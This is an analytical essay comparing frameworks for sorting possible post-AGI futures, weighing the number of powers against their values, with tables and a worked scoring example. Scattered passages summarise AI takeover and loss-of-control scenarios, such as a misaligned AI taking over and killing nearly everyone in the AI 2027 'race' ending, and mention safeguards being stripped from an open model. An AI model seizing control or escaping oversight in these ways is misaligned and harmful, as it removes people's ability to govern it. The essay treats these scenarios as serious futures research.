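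The interviews are weaker support. Most of the interviewees were experts in AI, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect the interviewees' interest in technical matters. The team also started with a different scheme, showing interviewees drafts sorted by how well people governed AGI. In one draft, strict controls allowed a new renaissance in science, and in another, fear of AGI stopped its development. The third covered failures of governance and had three versions, in which AGI dominated, one country or coalition seized control, or nonstate actors created a "neo-medieval" disorder. In the drafts, the question of who held power only distinguished one failure from another, but the team put it first in the final version.

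The report calls centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development, but the table doesn't show this. Each of the four outcomes appears in both rows, so a reader who knows only that one actor leads can't tell whether the United States gains, China gains, both lose or nobody builds AGI. The rows differ in how each outcome comes about. For example, development stops through a treaty in the top row and through conflict in the bottom one.

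The axes also overlap, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. If training AGI became cheap, no country could easily dominate its development, so the same cause would affect both the row and the column. In the bottom row, the second axis shows little more than who wins. Wright and Cairns advise planners to merge factors that are not independent, so they might have recommended looking for another axis.

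The rows describe the race to AGI, which may differ from the world that follows. In the coalition scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies end up with a widening lead. In the scenario where AGIs take over, several companies and armies are racing when they lose control.

The scheme leaves out who gains inside each country. "The United States gains power" covers both an elected government that shares its new wealth and a president who uses AGI to stay in office for life. Pavel and colleagues consider citizens' well-being where it seems particularly important to a scenario, but they don't sort scenarios by it.

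### Scenarios with two endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a similar axis more loosely in *Advanced AI*. They wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, after consulting experts and using morphological analysis, in which planners list many factors, give each several possible values and look for combinations that fit together. A chart then places the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. These axes serve more to describe the finished scenarios than to generate them. Özcan and colleagues warn that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate.

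Each scenario has more than one possible ending, so its position on the chart doesn't determine its outcome. In "The Plateau", AI progress slows and development is spread widely. One ending begins when a leading company's largest training run disappoints. Investors pull out, but cheap AI tools reach almost everyone and people have time to adapt. In the other ending, the run succeeds and a rival soon publishes the weights of a comparable model. By December 2027 a research collective has removed that model's safeguards, and ransomware then overwhelms small firms and local governments. Open development spreads the benefits of AI in the first ending, but it also spreads the danger in the second.

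In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate. They may power an economy of digital workers, or they may become too strong for governments to challenge. The chart counts this as concentrated development. Counting countries gives one leader, but counting owners gives several, as in the Northland example. Both scenarios run only to 2029, so they avoid the durability problem but are of little use for judging the centuries afterwards.

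CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) comes closer to recording a path. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank, and its report divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is about to achieve it.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have it.

This polarity scheme is divided into successive phases, which suits policymakers because they face different choices in each one. CNAS warns that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. It also stresses that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence, and other methods might do the same job more cheaply. CNAS also discusses large-scale loss of control and domestic political effects, either of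 which could weaken a country. The number of states with AGI is therefore a poor measure of how many powers there are. In the third phase the world could be unipolar, or it could remain bipolar because the state without AGI still has its nuclear weapons and most of its economy.

### Starting with the causes of polarity

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, go back a step and ask what would put one country ahead. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to imitate others later. Two answers to each question give eight worlds:

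| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | What the world looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | A race to get there first, with an uncertain winner |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads to many actors |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | The United States leads briefly |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation |
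| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread AI systems around the world |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | AI spreads much as earlier technologies did |

Polarity isn't one of Sullivan and Feldman's three axes, but it can be inferred from most of their worlds. They describe the second world as a unipolar moment and the fourth as a fleeting one. In 1958, Boulding similarly treated the number and size of states as a result of technology. If the answers on the three axes always settled the number of powers, there would be no need for a separate question about it. The exception is the first world, where the United States might reach superintelligence first, China might, or both might reach it, and the essay gives different advice for each case.

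One world may also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost overnight, moving the world from the second row to the first. They also accept that Beijing's choice will depend partly on how it answers the other two questions, so the three axes are not fully independent. They advise governments to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, hedge against the worst worlds and adjust the odds as evidence arrives. An axis for this purpose has to be something intelligence agencies can track. They can count chips and watch how quickly rivals reproduce a new capability, but would find it harder to track whose values will prevail.

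Sullivan and Feldman designed their scheme for the years before superintelligence. They say that if superintelligence were clearly within reach, the possibility of more limited progress would become irrelevant, and a new axis might then divide beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. So for the period that post-AGI schemes cover, they would consider sorting futures by something close to values. They don't say whether that axis should come before the others.

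They also define success in largely American terms, as national security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies. For a farmer in Kenya, several of the eight worlds might differ mainly in which country's AI systems reached her village.

### Asking questions in order

The order of the axes matters little in a matrix. Pavel and colleagues grouped their eight scenarios by row, but they could have grouped them by column without changing any of them. The first question in a decision tree matters much more, because it determines which questions follow.

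In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) arranges other writers' visions as a tree with six questions. Can people build a superintelligent machine? Will they? Would its takeoff be hard (very sudden) or soft? After a soft takeoff, would one power dominate the world? If so, would that power treat people well or badly? If no power dominated, how would people get along with the machines?

Polarity comes fourth in Bess's tree, after two questions about whether superintelligence will exist and one about takeoff speed. Bess asks about a hegemon only if the takeoff is soft, presumably because the first machine would almost certainly win in a very sudden one. Values come fifth, and only if there is a hegemon. This order makes sense if intentions matter most when nobody can resist them. But Bess never asks whether the powers in a world without a hegemon are benevolent, although this would probably make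 a big difference to how they treat people.

A tree can also begin with a decision. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one detailed story about the next few years, then split it into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". The split comes when the leading American developer has evidence that its AI may be misaligned and must decide whether to slow down. In the race ending, the AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, a very small number of people keep control of their AI. In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs reach a deal that ends the rivalry between the two countries, so a scheme based on polarity would have trouble separating these very different outcomes. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to make an accurate prediction, not to cover the range of possible futures.

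### Starting with how people live

Schemes that ignore polarity tend to describe what it would be like to live in each scenario. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark lists them without axes and compares them by asking, for example, whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, and whether humans are in control, safe and happy.

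Several of the twelve scenarios have a single power at the top. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society by strict rules and most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In "Zookeeper", an AI keeps some humans alive like zoo animals, and in "1984" a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. Sorting the list by polarity would group these four together, apart from "Libertarian Utopia", in which people, cyborgs and superintelligences live side by side under property rights. But someone choosing where to live would probably care more about the difference between "Benevolent Dictator" and "Zookeeper" than between "Benevolent Dictator" and "Libertarian Utopia".

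The list has the opposite weakness to the RAND table. It describes how people would live but offers little guidance on which futures are likely or how one might turn into another. That fits the purpose of Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which asked the public about its hopes for the future and was meant to include as many voices as possible.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a single question for the futures he most wants to avoid. In *The Precipice* (2020), he considers dystopias from which humanity could never recover, and sorts them by whether their inhabitants want them:

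- In an undesired dystopia almost nobody wants the world as it is, but people can't coordinate to change it. Ruinous competition could produce one.
- In an enforced dystopia a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else.
- In a desired dystopia most people want the world as it is, but they are mistaken about how much better it could be. They might, for example, fail for ever to recognise a serious injustice.

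Ord's categories partly overlap with polarity. An undesired dystopia usually involves several competing agents, since a single ruler who disliked the situation could change it. An enforced dystopia could have one dictator or several, and a desired dystopia could arise under any polarity. The categories do well on the leverage test because each kind of dystopia has a different remedy. Binding agreements would help with undesired dystopias, checks on rulers with enforced ones and open debate with desired ones.

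Ord's question is less reliable than it looks. After two generations of propaganda, people may sincerely want what their rulers once forced on their grandparents, so an enforced dystopia can become a desired one with no change in how anyone lives. The question also can't sort good futures, because Ord asks it only about bad ones.

Frase, in *Four Futures*, published in 2016, asks what might follow capitalism. His axes are equality or hierarchy, and abundance or scarcity:

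| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism | Socialism |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, machines could provide plenty for everyone, but an elite owns the technology and patents and charges for their use. Under exterminism, there isn't enough to go round and the rich no longer need workers, so they have little reason to keep them alive. Whether the world has abundance or scarcity depends on technology and environmental damage. Peter Frase thinks human work might survive under rentism even if machines could do it because, as quoted in a New Statesman article, "having power over others is, for many powerful people, its own reward".

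Frase's first axis includes a judgment about which futures are better. His publisher describes the four futures as the socialisms a successful Left might reach and the "barbarisms" that might follow if it failed. The scheme also leaves out rival states and AIs with aims of their own. A rentist neighbour could conquer a communist society, but Frase's table doesn't show whether such a neighbour exists.

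The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Main divisions | Where the number of powers comes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised development; who gains power | First | Who gains within each country |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of progress; concentration of development | One of two axes on the chart | The period after the first few years |
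| CNAS | Which states have AGI | First, in stages | Powers other than two states |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence; ease of catching up; China's strategy | As a result of the three axes | Whether superintelligence is beneficial |
| Bess | Six questions in order | Fourth | The values of several powers |
| Tegmark | None; twelve separate stories | Not a criterion | Causes and likelihoods |
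| Ord | Whether the inhabitants want their dystopia | Not a criterion | Good futures |
| Frase | Equality; abundance | Not a criterion | Rival states and AIs with their own aims |

### Aristotle's table

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle sorted constitutions by how many people rule and whose interest they serve. He thus gave the number of rulers and the quality of their rule a column or a row each:

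| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few people | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many people | Polity, a moderate constitutional government | Democracy, which for Aristotle was a fault |

In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a short 2026 workshop paper, Inoue applies this table to AI. Inoue matches rule by one to a singleton, and rule by a few to a multipolar world, in which a few states or companies hold superintelligence. Rule by many corresponds to an "ecosystem", an idea from Japanese AI alignment researchers in which AIs, people and companies all depend on one another.

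Inoue expects a singleton to resemble a good king if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. In a multipolar world, competition will probably lead the powers to serve themselves. They might form an aristocracy if they achieved unprecedented cooperation, but Inoue considers this highly improbable. An ecosystem looks more promising because every member has a reason to keep the network working. However, short-sighted agents might exhaust shared resources, or one agent's errors might spread to the rest.

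On this account, the number of rulers helps predict whose interest they serve, which would be a good reason to put polarity first if the prediction were sound. The prediction for ecosystems comes largely from defining them as groups whose members need one another. If AI replaced human work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the AIs could go on needing one another without needing people. The prediction for singletons depends on whom the AI is aligned with, since an AI aligned with a cruel ruler would still produce a tyranny.

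Aristotle's table is also hard to apply to the whole world, because he counted the people who jointly rule one city. Ten dictators in ten separate countries don't jointly rule anybody, and each subject has one ruler. A multipolar world is therefore a poor match for an oligarchy, and it may contain every constitution in the table.

Aristotle, too, treated the number of rulers as a secondary feature of a constitution. In the next chapter of Book III, he argued that the essential difference between oligarchy and democracy is whether the rich or the poor rule. He thought a city ruled by a rich majority would still be an oligarchy, and that oligarchies have few rulers only because the rich are usually few.

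Aristotle thought the number of rulers affected how good or bad a government could be. In Book IV of the *Politics*, he called kingship the first and most divine constitution, and tyranny, its corruption, the worst. Democracy was the most tolerable of the corrupt forms. On this ranking, rule by one person can be either the best government or the worst, so someone who knows only how many people rule knows how good or bad the government could be, but little about how well the city is governed.

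### Two people fill in the table

An invented example shows how two reasonable people could choose different main axes. Reduce the table to four futures and ask each person to rate them from 0 to 100:

| Future | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| One power with good values | 90 | 90 |
| One power with bad values | 0 | 30 |
| Many powers with good values | 70 | 10 |
| Many powers with bad values | 20 | 10 |

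Scorer A ranks one single-power scenario best of the four and another single-power scenario worst. Scorer B thinks competition among the powers eventually ruins the outcome, whatever they wanted at the start.

One way to choose a main axis is to see which one explains more of the variation in a person's ratings. A's ratings average 45, and their squared distances from that average total 45² + 45² + 25² + 25² = 5,300. The two one-power futures average 45 and so do the two many-power futures, so polarity explains none of the variation. The futures with good values average 80 and those with bad values average 10, each 35 from the overall average, so values explain 4 × 35² = 4,900 of the 5,300, or 92%. The other 8% comes from the combination of polarity and values, because having one power makes good values more beneficial and bad values more harmful.

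B's ratings average 35, and their squared distances from that average add up to 4,300. One-power futures average 60 and many-power futures average 10, so polarity accounts for 4 × 25² = 2,500 of that total, or 58%. Futures with good values average 50 and those with bad values average 20, so values account for 4 × 15² = 900, or 21%. The interaction between polarity and values accounts for the remaining 21%.

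| Share of variation explained by | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 0% | 58% |
| Values | 92% | 21% |
| Their combination | 8% | 21% |

A should therefore sort futures by values first, and B should sort them by polarity first. The calculation treats all four futures as equally likely, and different odds would change the percentages.

Despite the 0%, A can prefer one power or many, depending on p, the chance that the leading powers have good values. To A, a one-power world is worth 90p and a many-power world is worth 20 + 50p, so A prefers one power if p is above 50% and many powers if it is below. A therefore has to know something about values before forming an opinion on polarity. To B, one power is worth 30 + 60p and many powers are worth 10, so B prefers one power whatever p is.

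A simple comparison gives the same answer as the percentages. If someone on average prefers one power to many and good values to bad, polarity explains more than values only if they rate one power with bad values above many powers with good values. B rates the first at 30 and the second at 10, while A rates them at 0 and 70. Someone who instead prefers many powers on average should put polarity first only if they rate many powers with bad values above one power with good values.

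The choice of main axis therefore depends largely on a belief about competition, which determines how much good values are worth in a world of many powers. Other beliefs matter too. If A shared B's pessimism and rated both many-power futures at 10, leaving the one-power ratings at 90 and 0, polarity would explain 23% of the variation, up from zero. Values would still explain 38%, and the combination of the two would explain the other 38%. A would still put values first, because a single power with bad values would remain the worst future.

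That rating depends on what "bad values" brings to mind. Someone who pictures a selfish dictator whose subjects are alive and reasonably well fed might give the future 30 points, as B did. Someone who pictures an AI that turns everything into paperclips would give it 0. Two people could therefore agree that competition is ruinous and still choose different main axes, because one fears dictators more and the other fears machines more.
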